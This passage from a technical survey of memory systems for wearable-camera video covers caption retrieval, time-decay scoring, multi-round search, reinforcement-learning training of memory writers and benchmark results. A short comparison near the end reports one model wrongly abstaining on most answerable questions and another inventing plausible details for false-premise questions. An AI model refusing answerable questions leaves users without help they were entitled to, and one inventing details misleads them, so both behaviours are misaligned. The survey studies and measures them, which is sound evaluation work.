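They attribute this to the extra captions being plausible but wrong. A search for the keys might also return captions of Maya dropping her own keys into a drawer, or of the wearer's keys on the desk the day before. The reader then has to choose between several places, each correct for some moment. *EgoProbe* (2026) tests this difficulty by including wrong options that are correct for related events in the same wearer's recording.

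Retrieving 12 captions is unlikely to be best for every system. The videos average about eight minutes, or 33 captions, so even a random 12 would include any given caption 36% of the time. Finding the right caption would be much harder over a sixteen-hour day, when 12 would be only 0.3% of 3,840 such captions. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, which use longer histories, cutting the number of entries per search from 32 to 8 lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 53.9% on SuperMemory-VQA and from 52.8% to 51.0% on EgoLifeQA.

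All seven methods in the table search with the question followed by all the answer options, which a wearer wouldn't provide. If one option is "on top of the fridge", the query contains the words needed to find the 8:40 caption, which doesn't mention keys. The wrong options may also retrieve irrelevant captions, so the net effect on accuracy is uncertain. Calì and colleagues don't report results for searching with the question alone. The search models in MemLife and EgoCITE also receive the options before they search.

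### "Last", "usually" and "this morning"

If the wearer asks "When did I last drink tea?", every caption about tea matches well, and the embeddings don't show which is the latest. A question about what the wearer "usually" does requires captions from many different days, which a similarity search doesn't ensure. The meaning of "this morning" depends on when the wearer asks, and a caption written at 8:15 is unlikely to contain those words.

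Zhang and colleagues found time-related words in 76% of EgoLifeQA questions. WorldMM answered 47.1% of those questions correctly and 56.9% of the others. Similarity search may not be the only reason for this gap, because the time-related questions could also be harder. A GPT-5.4 agent that worked from the text of the whole week scored 51.6% on them and, based on its overall score, about 66% on the others, a wider gap than WorldMM's.

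EgoCITE, Zhang and colleagues' system, has a language model infer a time range from the question. "This morning" might become 6:00 to 12:00, and "last time" becomes the moment of asking. Each entry's score is then

score = S × 0.99ʰ

where S is its similarity to the query and h is the number of hours between the entry and the nearest end of the range. For entries inside the range, h is zero.

Suppose an entry from 72 hours ago reads "I drink tea in the kitchen" and has a similarity of 0.80 to the question about the last tea, while one from two hours ago reads "I sip from the blue mug" and has a similarity of 0.60. The older entry scores 0.80 × 0.99⁷² ≈ 0.39 and the newer one 0.60 × 0.99² ≈ 0.59. The newer entry therefore ranks first, which is correct if the mug held tea.

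The same arithmetic can rank the right moment too low. Suppose the wearer asks where they last put their passport. They put it in a desk drawer 72 hours ago (0.80), and two hours ago Maya talked about renewing hers (0.60). The conversation now ranks higher because the rule favors whatever is recent and roughly on the subject, whether or not it is the kind of event the wearer means.

In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the rule moved the first cupcake of the week from 24th place to 4th, and the last appearance of milk from 26th to 8th. The researchers chose 0.99 by testing four values on 100 questions. Accuracy was 81% at 0.99 and 76% at both 0.98 and 0.995, a difference of only five questions, so the best value is still very uncertain.

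The hourly factor of 0.99 would also need to change for a longer record. EgoCITE counts hours on a timeline that joins the recordings end to end. The EgoLife week has about 44 hours per person, so the factor can't reduce any entry's score by much more than a third. A month of sixteen-hour days has 480 hours, and 0.99⁴⁸⁰ is about 0.008. A perfect match from a month outside the range would rank below almost anything inside it.

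*Vinci2* (2026) uses a strict time window instead. The model adds a phrase such as "last day" to its query, and the system searches only the captions from that period. This leaves far fewer candidates, but if the model picks the wrong day, the search can't find the answer. Zhang and colleagues prefer gradual decay for this reason, since people use phrases like "at noon" loosely.

### Searching more than once

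The question about the keys is easier to answer with two searches, because the first turns up the fruit bowl and the second can include it in the query. A single search would have to include the bowl before any result had shown that it matters.

MemLife's reader can take five kinds of action:

- rewrite the question as a search query, a time interval or both
- search the memory for the entries most similar to the query, within the interval if there is one
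- fetch every entry from an interval
- fetch frames and the transcript from an interval, if the system has kept the video
- answer

The reader has at most ten rounds, with one search, fetch or answer in each. In one example, the wearer wants the name of a pizza place. The first search finds the pizza, but the name on the box is unclear, so the reader fetches the next three minutes of entries and finds "Luna Pizza Kitchen". In another, the question is what Alice doesn't eat. A search using the four answer options finds nothing useful, so the reader rewrites the query to focus on not eating and finds Alice's remark, "I don't eat cream."

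Such sequences are less common than the design suggests. The reader uses about three rounds per question, including the one in which it answers, and fetches a whole interval for only one to seven questions per benchmark. On SuperMemory-VQA it almost never limits a search by time. A simpler feature, giving the reader its results in time order, raised EgoLifeQA accuracy from 50.6% to 52.8%.

On SuperMemory-VQA, accuracy fell from 63.0% on questions the reader answered after one search or fetch to 47.1% on questions that took six to nine rounds. The reader keeps searching mainly when a question is hard, so this drop doesn't show that the extra searches did harm.

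EgoCITE uses two agents, which are language models with separate instructions. The drafting agent runs up to five rounds of searches. For each search, it chooses a query, one of EgoCITE's groups of entries and, if useful, a time range, which it can revise as results come in. It adds everything it finds to a pool. The sampling agent then reviews the pool once and normally keeps 5 to 15 entries. Its instructions are to favor the latest entries for questions with "last", the earliest for "first", and a spread across the whole period for "usually". A decay rule can't provide that spread because it favors entries close to a single time, and a habit recurs over many.

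Zhang and colleagues ran all 2,905 EgoLifeQA questions with different limits on the number of rounds, which gives a fairer measure of what extra searching adds. They measured time and cost on a smaller sample.

| Version | Hit rate | Accuracy | Input tokens | Time | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoCITE, 1 round | 36.5% | 58.7% | 9,288 | 15.2 s | $0.034 |
| EgoCITE, 3 rounds | 48.6% | 62.6% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
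| EgoCITE, 5 rounds | 49.6% | 63.8% | 31,670 | 32.0 s | $0.110 |
| GPT-5.4 agent with the full text | not applicable | 54.9% | 783,123 | 32.5 s | $3.979 |

Most of the gain comes by the third round. Accuracy on questions about tasks rose by ten points between one round and three, while accuracy on questions about habits didn't improve until the fifth. Going from one round to five costs about $1.50 for each additional correct answer. The delay may matter more than the cost to someone who is trying to leave the house and can't find their keys. MemLife, running on a much smaller model, took 13 to 21 seconds per question.

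The comparison with the GPT-5.4 agent is uneven. Zhang and colleagues measured the agent's cost on questions asked one at a time but its accuracy on batches of 50, and batching may have lowered its accuracy.

Even with five rounds, the search found the annotated moment for only half the questions. Accuracy was 14.2 points higher than the hit rate, so the system must have answered at least 14.2% of the questions correctly without finding that moment. Zhang and colleagues put this share at 12.6%, which doesn't fit their other figures. Some of these correct answers will be lucky guesses among four options, and others will rest on useful moments that the annotators didn't mark. Zhang and colleagues also report that the system found the moment but still answered wrongly for 11.3% of questions.

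### Training a model to search

MemLife and EgoCITE use instructions to guide their searches, while *Ego-R1* (2025) trains a language model to search. The model first learns to write valid tool calls from synthetic conversations that show tools in use step by step. It then practices over several turns with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Fixed rules determine the reward.

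Xiong and colleagues trained MemLife's reader with reinforcement learning on SuperMemory-VQA, rewarding both correct answers and finding the evidence. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.0%, but the gain didn't carry over to another set of recordings, EgoLifeQA. There, recall of the evidence rose from 48.4% to 59.0% while accuracy slipped from 52.8% to 51.4%. The drop is only seven questions, but this is another case where finding more of the evidence didn't improve the answers.

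When Xiong and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the reader learned to stop after a single search. Its accuracy rose to 66.1% on SuperMemory-VQA, where a question has about four hours of video behind it on average, but fell to 49.8% on EgoLifeQA, where the average is nearly 23 hours. The researchers suggest that one search is often enough for a short history but too little for a long one. A reader trained on a few hours of someone's life might therefore need retraining as the record grows.

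### "My mug"

A wearer who asks "Where did I put my mug?" knows that the mug is blue but doesn't say so, and a search for "mug" will return Maya's white one just as readily. *Ego-Grounding for Personalized Question-Answering in Egocentric Videos* tests questions about "my things", "my activities" and "my past". GPT-5 answered 46% of them correctly, compared with 85% for people.

*EgoMemory* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a record of each person's objects. The records contain 165,795 object descriptions from 245 Ego4D videos by 45 people, covering attributes such as color, brand and use. The paper's search system, EgoRetriever, picks out the object in the question and tallies how that person's past entries describe it. It gives GPT-4o this tally and a frame from an earlier clip. GPT-4o infers what the person means, checks its reasoning against the record and describes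 what the right clip should look like. A video-language model then finds the clips that best match the description.

To test whether the personal record matters, Tang and colleagues swapped it for someone else's.

| Object record supplied | Right clip ranked first | Right clip in top three |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 23.2% | 47.8% |
| None | 18.0% | 36.9% |
| Another person's, chosen at random | 16.2% | 35.1% |
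| The least similar person's | 14.1% | 30.8% |

Giving the system the wrong person's record led to worse results than giving it none, which is good evidence that it uses personal details and doesn't just benefit from a longer prompt. But the scores are low, given that each person has only 9 to 61 clips to search. The right clip came first less than a quarter of the time. It was in the top three nearly half the time, so showing the wearer several candidates would be more useful than showing only the first.

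Of 100 failures that Tang and colleagues examined, 74 came from confusing similar objects. In one, a person asks where they put the spanner. Their record describes a spanner as green 52 times and blue twice, so the system looks for a green one and finds it beside a lawnmower. The right clip shows a blue spanner on a black drawer. Counting past descriptions helps the system find the usual object but misleads it when the person is asking about a different one.

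The record also marks an object as personal mainly because it appears repeatedly. In a shared kitchen, Maya's mug would appear nearly as often as the wearer's, so telling whose mug is whose would require evidence of who drinks from which.

### Searching the pictures directly

A search can also work without captions. *MemoriEase 4.0* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model called SigLIP2 to turn pictures and text into the same kind of embedding, so the system can compare a written query with a picture directly. It first extracts details such as the hour, day and place from the query and discards pictures that don't fit. Then it ranks the rest by cosine similarity to the query. The user can mark good results, and the system combines their embeddings with the query's to find similar pictures.

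Tran and colleagues entered MemoriEase in the 2026 Lifelog Search Challenge, which used about 18 months of one lifelog. In one type of task, users had three minutes to find as many pictures matching a description as they could. MemoriEase came first of 15 teams at this. Its median time to find a first correct picture was 23 seconds, half the median for the field. It came third at finding one particular moment.

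The system came eleventh in question answering. For these tasks, it retrieves events, reranks their written descriptions and passes the best to a language model that reasons step by step. It solved six of nine tasks, taking a median of 165 seconds, compared with 137 for the field. Tran and colleagues suggest reducing the reranking for simple questions to save time.

The contrast partly reflects the tasks. Picture search does well when the user wants a scene, such as a beach, and can reject bad results by eye. It does less well when pictures from the wrong date also look right. For a stop at a petrol station one evening, MemoriEase found suitable pictures from 2020, but the stop was in January 2019. Text also did much better than pictures in WorldMM's results on EgoLifeQA, where many questions concern speech and habits.

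Counting is harder still, because the search has to find every event, while one good entry can be enough to find the keys. In one task, the team had to find how many intercontinental flights the lifelogger took in 2019. They submitted 5, 6, 8 and 10 as the system found more evidence, but never reached the correct answer, 12. A search limited to a dozen entries would find all the flights only if every entry was correct.

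## Training a model to decide what to write down

Suppose the wearer puts a passport in a drawer while sorting papers at a desk, and wants it three weeks later. The model's entry will help only if it mentions the passport, and not just the papers, the lamp or a phone call in the background.

Writing down everything fills entries with trivial details, which make them harder to tell apart and slower to read. Storing pictures instead would postpone the choice of which details matter until someone asks a question, as *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026) notes for agents that act in physical surroundings.

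Most of the systems described so far leave the choice to a prompt. A few train the writer to make it.

### A writer designed by hand

MemLife, from Meta, starts by prompting Qwen3.5-9B to write one self-contained paragraph about each 30-second segment. The model receives eight frames and the transcript. If the frames are evenly spaced, they are almost four seconds apart, so a two-second action can fall between them. The prompt includes a warning that the paragraph will be the only record of the moment.

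Xiong and colleagues designed the writer to use speech and pictures together, so an entry should include facts that are only mentioned aloud. The writer matches names in the speech to people and objects in the frames, which can turn "a woman hands me a booklet" into "Maya hands me my passport." It writes in the first person because wearers ask questions that way.

They tested the choices by adding them one at a time. The "trained" columns show the same writers after training with MemOpt, which is described below.

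| Writer design | SuperMemory-VQA, untrained | SuperMemory-VQA, trained | EgoLifeQA, untrained | EgoLifeQA, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and pictures | 52.33% | 56.98% | 52.80% | 52.60% |
| + names | 54.09% | 59.87% | 52.00% | 54.40% |
| + first person | 56.50% | 60.35% | 52.80% | 56.60% |

Without training, using names and the first person added 4.2 points on SuperMemory-VQA and nothing on EgoLifeQA. Every version combined speech with pictures, so the table doesn't show how much combining them contributes.

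The reason given for writing entries in the first person is also doubtful. When Xiong and colleagues reworded the test questions in the third person, the untrained system did no worse (57.0% on SuperMemory-VQA and 55.4% on EgoLifeQA). Perhaps first-person entries help mainly by showing clearly who did what.

Giving the writer the previous segment's transcript and entry lowered SuperMemory-VQA accuracy to 54.3%. Lando and colleagues found a similar effect with captions. MemLife therefore writes each entry independently.

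### Two ways to lose a passport

Xiong and colleagues use information theory to separate the writer's failures from the search's. Their equation has five ingredients:

- Q is the question and A is its correct answer.
- V is the video recorded before the question.
- M is the memory that the writer produced from V.
- C is the context, meaning the entries that the search returns from M.
- H(A|Q,C) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the question and the retrieved entries. Two equally likely answers amount to one bit of uncertainty, and four amount to two bits.

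Conditional mutual information, written I, is the amount by which one more piece of evidence reduces that uncertainty. For someone who already has the question and the memory, the video is worth

I(A;V|Q,M) = H(A|Q,M) − H(A|Q,M,V)

The total loss is the extra uncertainty that comes from having the retrieved entries instead of the video. Adding and subtracting H(A|Q,M) splits it in two:

H(A|Q,C) − H(A|Q,V) = [H(A|Q,M) − H(A|Q,V)] + [H(A|Q,C) − H(A|Q,M)]

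The writer made M from V alone, so someone with the whole video learns nothing more about the answer from M. That means H(A|Q,V) equals H(A|Q,M,V), and the first bracket is I(A;V|Q,M). Likewise, the search made C from Q and M alone, so H(A|Q,M) equals H(A|Q,M,C), and the second bracket is I(A;M|Q,C). The result is

H(A|Q,C) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q,M) + I(A;M|Q,C)

The first term on the right measures what the writer lost, and the second measures what the search missed. The equation holds only if the reader has no access to the video, so MemOpt blocks that access during training.

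Suppose the passport could equally well be in the desk drawer, the suitcase, a coat or a backpack, which is two bits of uncertainty, and the video settles the matter. If the entry reads "I sort some papers," the memory leaves all four places open. The writer has lost two bits, and no search can recover them. If the entry reads "I put my passport in the desk drawer" but the search returns other entries, the writer has lost nothing and the search has missed two bits. (Strictly, both terms are averages over many questions.)

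If the passport is in the drawer but the entry reads "I put my passport in the suitcase," a language model would take this literally and send the wearer to the wrong place. The equation might still show no loss, because entropy depends on what an ideal reader who knows the writer's habits could work out. If the writer put "suitcase" whenever the passport went into the drawer, and at no other time, that reader would know that "suitcase" meant the drawer.

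A fuller version of the equation adds a term for the mismatch between the actual reader's probabilities and the ideal reader's. That term combines the effect of false entries with the reader's reasoning mistakes, so Xiong and colleagues check each entry against the video.

### How MemOpt scores a description

MemOpt trains the writer with reinforcement learning and keeps the reader fixed. Of the ten people in SuperMemory-VQA, it uses data from six for training, two for choosing the best version of the writer, and two for the final test. Of the 4,445 training segments, 1,451 contain evidence for at least one training question, and only those segments produce rewards.

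For each one, the writer generates five candidate descriptions. Frozen copies of the same 9-billion-parameter model help grade them, so the method needs no stronger model. The method uses three rewards, each between 0 and 1.

**Faithfulness** applies to every token separately. The grading model receives the frames, the transcript and the candidate, with instructions to copy the candidate out and correct only what the segment doesn't support. The reward for a token is

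F = 1 − (p_best − p_token)

where p_best is the probability of the grading model's preferred next token and p_token the probability of the token in the candidate. If the candidate mentions a "locked drawer" and the video shows no lock, the model might give "drawer" 0.85 and "locked" 0.05. The word "locked" then scores 0.2.

**Informativeness** depends on the training questions, which the writer never receives. The grading model uses each question, its answer and the segment to generate a key fact, such as "The wearer puts a passport in a drawer." It then estimates the probability that the candidate implies this fact.

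**Retrievability** measures whether the reader would find the candidate. At the start of each pass through the training data, the reader answers the training questions and the system saves the reader's searches. The system later repeats those searches with the candidate in place of the old entry. The reward is the share of the segment's questions for which the searches return the candidate.

MemOpt multiplies the three rewards to get a score x for each token. It compares that score with the rest of the group:

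advantage = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of the candidates' mean scores and σ measures how far the token scores spread around it. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A separate penalty keeps the writer close to its original behavior.

Here is an invented example with three candidates, counting each word as one token:

| Candidate | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Retrievability | Score | Advantage |
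|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I put my passport in the desk drawer | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.77 |
| I put my passport in the locked drawer | 1 ("locked": 0.2) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 ("locked": 0.18) | +0.77 ("locked": −0.91) |
| I tidy the desk and close the drawer | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −1.33 |

The candidates' mean scores are 0.90, 0.81 and 0, so μ is 0.57, and σ is about 0.43. Training makes only the invented word less likely in the second candidate. It makes every word of the third less likely because that sentence, though true, doesn't help answer the question.

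To check the faithfulness scores, one person examined 50 phrases that the grading model had flagged and agreed that 39 were unsupported. This check did not measure how many unsupported phrases the grader missed. The grader and the writer are copies of one model, so they may also make the same mistakes. If both identify a dark red notebook as a passport, the error does not lower the score.

### What the training changed

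Accuracy rose from 56.50% to 60.35% on SuperMemory-VQA (24 more correct answers out of 623) and from 52.80% to 56.60% on EgoLifeQA (19 more out of 500). EgoLifeQA was not used in training. A second training run with about a third fewer questions produced most of the same gain, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

The hit rate, which Xiong and colleagues call recall, rose by only one to two points, so most of the improvement seems to come from what the entries contain. The entries for EgoLife also grew from an average of 238 tokens to 371, and some of the gain there may come just from writing more.

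The gains on SuperMemory-VQA were very uneven. In this table, the changes in correct answers are calculated from the published percentages, and each training example is a question paired with a segment that helps answer it.

| Question type | Before | After | Change in correct answers | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 63.4% | 79.7% | +20 | 602 |
| Intentions | 77.4% | 88.2% | +10 | 469 |
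| In-context retrieval | 43.2% | 45.5% | +2 | 709 |
| Order of events | 57.4% | 56.5% | −1 | 762 |
| Object locations | 52.3% | 50.5% | −2 | 277 |
| Visual details | 44.1% | 39.2% | −5 | 236 |

Conversations and intentions account for more than the whole net gain. For questions like the one about the passport, training made no clear difference.

One question about visual details asks for the brand of a microwave. The untrained writer recorded a Frigidaire, while the trained one mentioned only a stainless steel microwave, and the reader replied that the question couldn't be answered. Xiong and colleagues link the loss on visual-detail questions to their small number of training examples. That can't be the full explanation, since questions about the order of events had the most examples and gained nothing. In *MemEye*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 memory methods and found that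 they also struggle to preserve fine visual detail.

A stronger reader reduces the benefit. With Qwen3.6-27B reading the entries, the gains in single runs were 1.0 point on SuperMemory-VQA and 0.6 on EgoLifeQA. When Xiong and colleagues ran this reader five times with some randomness, EgoLifeQA improved by 4.2 points (95% interval 1.4 to 7.0). SuperMemory-VQA fell by 1.5 points, though that drop could be due to chance.

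They point out that the larger reader already did nearly as well from the untrained entries as from the source video, which left little to gain. Even so, the benefit of training the writer disappeared on the dataset that supplied the training questions. The writer may have learned partly to make entries easier for a small model to use. Switching to the larger reader also raised scores more than training the writer did. With untrained entries, the larger reader scored 10.4 points higher than the smaller one on SuperMemory-VQA and 6.8 points higher on EgoLifeQA.

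### What each reward does

| Training signal for the writer | SuperMemory-VQA | EgoLifeQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.50% | 52.80% |
| Retrievability | 53.45% | 54.40% |
| Retrievability and informativeness | 60.03% | 51.40% |
| All three rewards | 60.35% | 56.60% |
| Imitation of a 27-billion-parameter model | 57.78% | 53.00% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 57.46% | 52.60% |

Of the three, Xiong and colleagues tried only retrievability on its own. It raised the hit rate on both tests but lowered accuracy on SuperMemory-VQA by three points.

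Adding the informativeness reward brought most of the gain on SuperMemory-VQA but left accuracy on EgoLifeQA below its starting point. Adding the faithfulness reward then produced 26 more correct answers on EgoLifeQA but only two more on SuperMemory-VQA. One possible explanation is that a model rewarded for stating useful facts learns which facts tend to be useful in the training households and begins to state them elsewhere without enough evidence, which the faithfulness reward would discourage.

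### Copying a stronger model or rewarding the answer

The model that writes M3-Agent's memories learned by imitation. In *Seeing, Listening, Remembering, and Reasoning*, Long, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro jointly describe video clips, and used a separate procedure to match faces to voices. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,752 of the resulting examples. On videos filmed from a robot's viewpoint, accuracy was 30.7% with the trained model's memories, compared with 25.3% with the untrained model's and 28.7% with memories written by Gemini alone.

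The small model therefore did better than one of its teachers, but the comparison favored it because Long and colleagues had trained the search model on the small model's memories. Knowing who was who also mattered a great deal, as accuracy fell to 19.5% without the links between faces and voices.

Imitation did little to improve MemLife, as the table shows, but the larger model it copied wrote entries that were hardly better. With the same reader, those entries gave 57.14% on SuperMemory-VQA and 55.20% on EgoLifeQA. Imitating a much stronger model might help more.

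Rewarding correct final answers is an unreliable way to train the writer, because the reader can guess correctly from a useless entry or reason badly from a perfect one. A single right-or-wrong signal also doesn't show which words in a long paragraph mattered. In Xiong and colleagues' test, this reward barely improved the writer. M3-Agent uses this kind of reward only to train its search model, which gained ten points on the robot videos.

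*Task-Focused Memorization for Multimodal Agents* (Zou, He and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach with a system called TaskMem. In the first phase of training, other models judge whether each memory is accurate and free of repetition. With these rewards alone, the memory-writing model learned to produce short, safe entries with little in them. Zou and colleagues therefore added a reward for richness, which ranks candidate memories for the same clip by how much they contain.

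The second phase takes place once the system is in use. A model infers what the user cares about from a handful of recent questions and compares pairs of candidate memories for relevance. Training then adjusts only 2,048 added parameters so that the writer favors the preferred memories. The reward does not depend on the final answers.

Accuracy on EgoLife questions rose from 38.4% to 39.6% after the first training phase and to 45.4% after the second. Putting the same recent questions into the prompt, with no training, gave 40.0%. For text-only agents, *AdaMem* (Chen, 2026) reports that learning what to remember raised accuracy by up to 9.0% while reducing the size of the memory by 9%.

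### Does training narrow the memory?

TaskMem is designed to narrow what it records. Zou and colleagues tested how specific the result was by using memories tuned for other purposes to answer questions about recognizing objects. Accuracy was 65.7% before the second phase and 69.7% after tuning on object questions. Tuning on questions about counting, reading text or visual attributes gave 65.0% in each case, so the wrong focus brought no benefit but lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

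The test is easier than real use in one respect, because each stream contained a single type of question and recent questions were therefore a reliable guide to the next ones. A wearer may ask about recipes for a month and then lose a passport. Tuning the writer on passport questions at that point would change only the entries it writes later.

MemOpt aims for a general improvement, and its gain on EgoLifeQA is good evidence that the writer model learned more than which details are needed to answer the training questions. Training neither penalizes nor rewards recording details unrelated to those questions, and there are signs that it shifted which details the model records.

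In one published pair of entries about a card game, the untrained writer model listed the seven of hearts, the ten of spades and the ace of diamonds, but attributed someone else's remark to the wearer. The trained model quoted the conversation with the right speakers, but mentioned only cards of "various suits and numbers." Its entry is more useful for answering questions about who said what, but can't be used to identify the cards. The length limit doesn't explain the omission, because trained entries on SuperMemory-VQA average 281 tokens and the limit is 512.

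MemOpt's gain also depends on how the questions are worded. On SuperMemory-VQA, it was 3.9 points for first-person questions like those in the training set, but only 0.3 for the same questions in the third person. On EgoLifeQA, the same change reduced the gain from 3.8 points to 1.4.

More varied training questions might help, though the evidence comes from models trained to read memory rather than write it. Xiong and colleagues' trained reader improved on SuperMemory-VQA but slipped on EgoLifeQA. *Programmatic Multimodal Memory* (2026) reports a reader trained on SuperMemory-VQA and two other datasets, and the first stage of its training raised EgoLifeQA accuracy by 15.0 points. The two projects differ in other ways, so the variety of the data may not be the cause. A more direct test for a writer would be to leave one type of question out of training and see whether its entries can still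 be used to answer questions of that type.

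## How accurate the answers are

Scores on the main tests of 2026 range from about 40% to about 80%. The highest and lowest scores come from tests that use the same week of recordings, so the questions account for much of the spread.

### Four tests and their questions

In EgoLife, six people shared a house for a week and wore Aria glasses. Zhang and colleagues describe its original test, EgoLifeQA, as 2,905 manually annotated questions with four options each, such as "What did I last put on the shelf?" Each question comes with the time it is asked and a marked moment that should contain the answer.

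Many papers use only 500 of these questions, all about one person's week. Xiong and colleagues count an average of 1.1 marked segments per question in that subset, lasting 32 seconds in total, so most questions depend on one short moment. Alam and colleagues cite a question about what the wearer usually uses to control a computer. The marked evidence is a single view of the wearer using a touchpad, which can't show what they usually use.

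Alam and colleagues designed SuperMemory-VQA to reflect more closely what people forget in daily life. Ten people recorded 52.9 hours of video, 3 to 12 hours each, mostly in a short-term rental. A lab member took part in every session, and participants loosely followed scripts such as a recipe or the rules of a board game. Gemini 3 Flash captioned the video. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted questions from the captions and checked them against clips, and people then reviewed and edited the questions. Model fees came to about $3,900 for 4,853 questions of six kinds.

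| Kind of memory | Example |
|---|---|
| Object locations | "I cannot find the black scissors. Where did I leave them last?" |
| Conversations | "Where did I say we should meet after this?" |
| Visual details | "Was I supposed to add the spices now or after frying?" |
| In-context retrieval | "My bus leaves in 20 minutes. Will the dryer finish up in time?" |
| Order of events | "Did I miss any ingredients when preparing the marinade?" |
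| Intentions | "What did I intend to do after I finished this?" |

EgoMem is one half of LifeDialBench, the benchmark from Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*. It uses EgoLife as its source, with dialogue and summaries generated by the language model Qwen3-235B. Its 939 questions cover single events, several events together, details of an event, and times. They refer to the wearer by name, so a question about the keys might be "Where did Jake put his keys?" (an invented example).

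*EgoMemReason* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also started from EgoLife, but its questions can't be answered from any single moment. GPT-5 described the video and GPT-5.2 drafted the questions. Six annotators then spent about 20 minutes on each question that passed automatic filtering, and only 15% of the drafts survived both stages. Answering one of the final 500 questions takes an average of 5.1 separate pieces of video. One of them is "Where is the person most likely to go after lunch?" Many of the questions have more than four options, so guessing scores 16.8%.

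### Results on SuperMemory-VQA

Alam and colleagues tested ten models inside two existing systems. Video-RAG searches the transcripts, any text visible in the frames, and a list of detected objects. It then gives the model the results and 32 frames from the most relevant half-hour. EgoButler combines EgoGPT-style captions with the EgoRAG search, and in these tests each model wrote its own captions. The table shows results for the four commercial models and the two open ones that did best with Video-RAG.

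| Model | Video-RAG: accuracy | Video-RAG: answerability F1 | EgoButler: accuracy | EgoButler: answerability F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.0% | 83.9 | 54.1% | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.2% | 67.4 | 42.6% | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 78.3 | 48.0% | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.8% | 77.6 | 46.0% | 75.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.6% | 67.2 | 41.5% | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 45.5% | 56.6 | 39.1% | 44.2 |

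The best accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording of the questions provides few clues to the answers, since a Qwen model given only the text of one person's 1,017 questions scored 23.8%.

Each question offers three specific answers, a vague one, and the option to abstain. If the keys are on top of the fridge, the vague answer would be "in the kitchen". When a question is unanswerable, only abstaining earns credit. Vague answers earn no credit toward accuracy, but giving them half credit would raise the score of the best system, Flash with Video-RAG, by only 3.5 points.

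The answerability score ignores which answer the system picks and grades only its decision to answer or abstain:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

R is the share of answerable questions that the system tries to answer. P is the share of its attempts that concern answerable questions.

Flash's F1 of 83.9 is far higher than its accuracy, but only slightly higher than the score of about 82 that a system would get by never abstaining. About 30% of the questions appear to be unanswerable, so such a system would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.70.

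The 30% share of unanswerable questions is an estimate from other published figures. Alam and colleagues report that Flash answered 42.9% of answerable questions correctly and wrongly abstained on 39.9%. A model that abstains that often on answerable questions can't reach an F1 above about 75. Flash's F1 is higher than that with Video-RAG, so the reported rates fit EgoButler instead. Combining them with Flash's accuracy and F1 under EgoButler gives the estimate. At that share, a system that always abstained would get about 30% accuracy, more than one that guessed.

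### Why Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Flash

Pro is the larger model, yet it scored 7.8 points below Flash with Video-RAG and 11.5 points below with EgoButler. Alam and colleagues attribute this mainly to caution. Pro wrongly abstained on 70.9% of answerable questions. The same arithmetic gives a rough picture of what each model does with 100 questions under EgoButler:

| Outcome | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
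| Correct answer | 30 | 16 |
| Vague or wrong answer to an answerable question | 12 | 5 |
| Abstained although the record had the answer | 28 | 49 |
| Correctly abstained | 24 | 27 |
| Gave an answer although the record had none | 6 | 3 |

When Flash gave an answer, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with about 66% for Pro. Pro was more cautious and gave half as many misleading answers as Flash, but mostly because it gave half as many answers. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on the question. A wrong answer about where someone left their scissors does little harm, but they could come to harm if they are wrongly told whether they have already taken their tablets.

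The examples that Alam and colleagues examined fit this pattern. When asked to compare two rents paid during a game of Monopoly, Flash found both payments and subtracted, while Pro abstained even though it had the evidence. When a question assumed something that never happened, Flash tended to make up a plausible detail and Pro correctly refused to answer.

Flash may also have had an advantage because the questions started from captions it wrote, so details it tends to overlook were less likely to become questions. Human reviewers could add missing details, and nobody has measured how large this advantage is. Flash led Pro by only 11 questions out of 500 in EgoMemReason, where other models wrote the captions and questions and there is no option to abstain.

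### Later models

Xiong and colleagues ran three systems with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On SuperMemory-VQA they used 623 questions about two of the ten people, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the 61.0% for the whole set. In each row of the table, the same model writes and reads the memories.

| Model | SuperMemory-VQA: EgoRAG | EGAgent | MemLife | EgoLifeQA: EgoRAG | EGAgent | MemLife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
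| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.3% | 43.7% | 56.5% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.4% | 53.6% | 67.9% | 51.4% | 44.6% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.7% | 61.6% | 68.4% | 55.8% | 46.8% | 69.2% |

Moving from the smallest model to Gemini 3.5 Flash added 12 to 16 points to MemLife but only 3 to 8 to EgoRAG. One likely reason is that EgoRAG searches only once, while MemLife lets a stronger model search again. (MemLife is the researchers' own system, and they ran its rivals themselves.)

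In MemLife, the open Gemma model came within two points of Gemini 3.5 Flash, so people who prefer to keep their recordings at home may lose little accuracy. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so current models would probably score higher.

### Comparing systems on EgoLifeQA

Zhang and colleagues compared their system, EgoCITE, with other memory systems and with long-context agents, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had tools such as keyword search and Python. The agents received captions and transcripts of the whole week, 700,000 to 900,000 tokens of text, because the video itself would not fit in their context windows.

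| System | Model | Accuracy on 2,905 questions |
|---|---|---|
| EgoCITE | GPT-5.4 | 63.8% |
| EgoCITE | Qwen3.6-27B | 61.5% |
| Long-context agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.2% |
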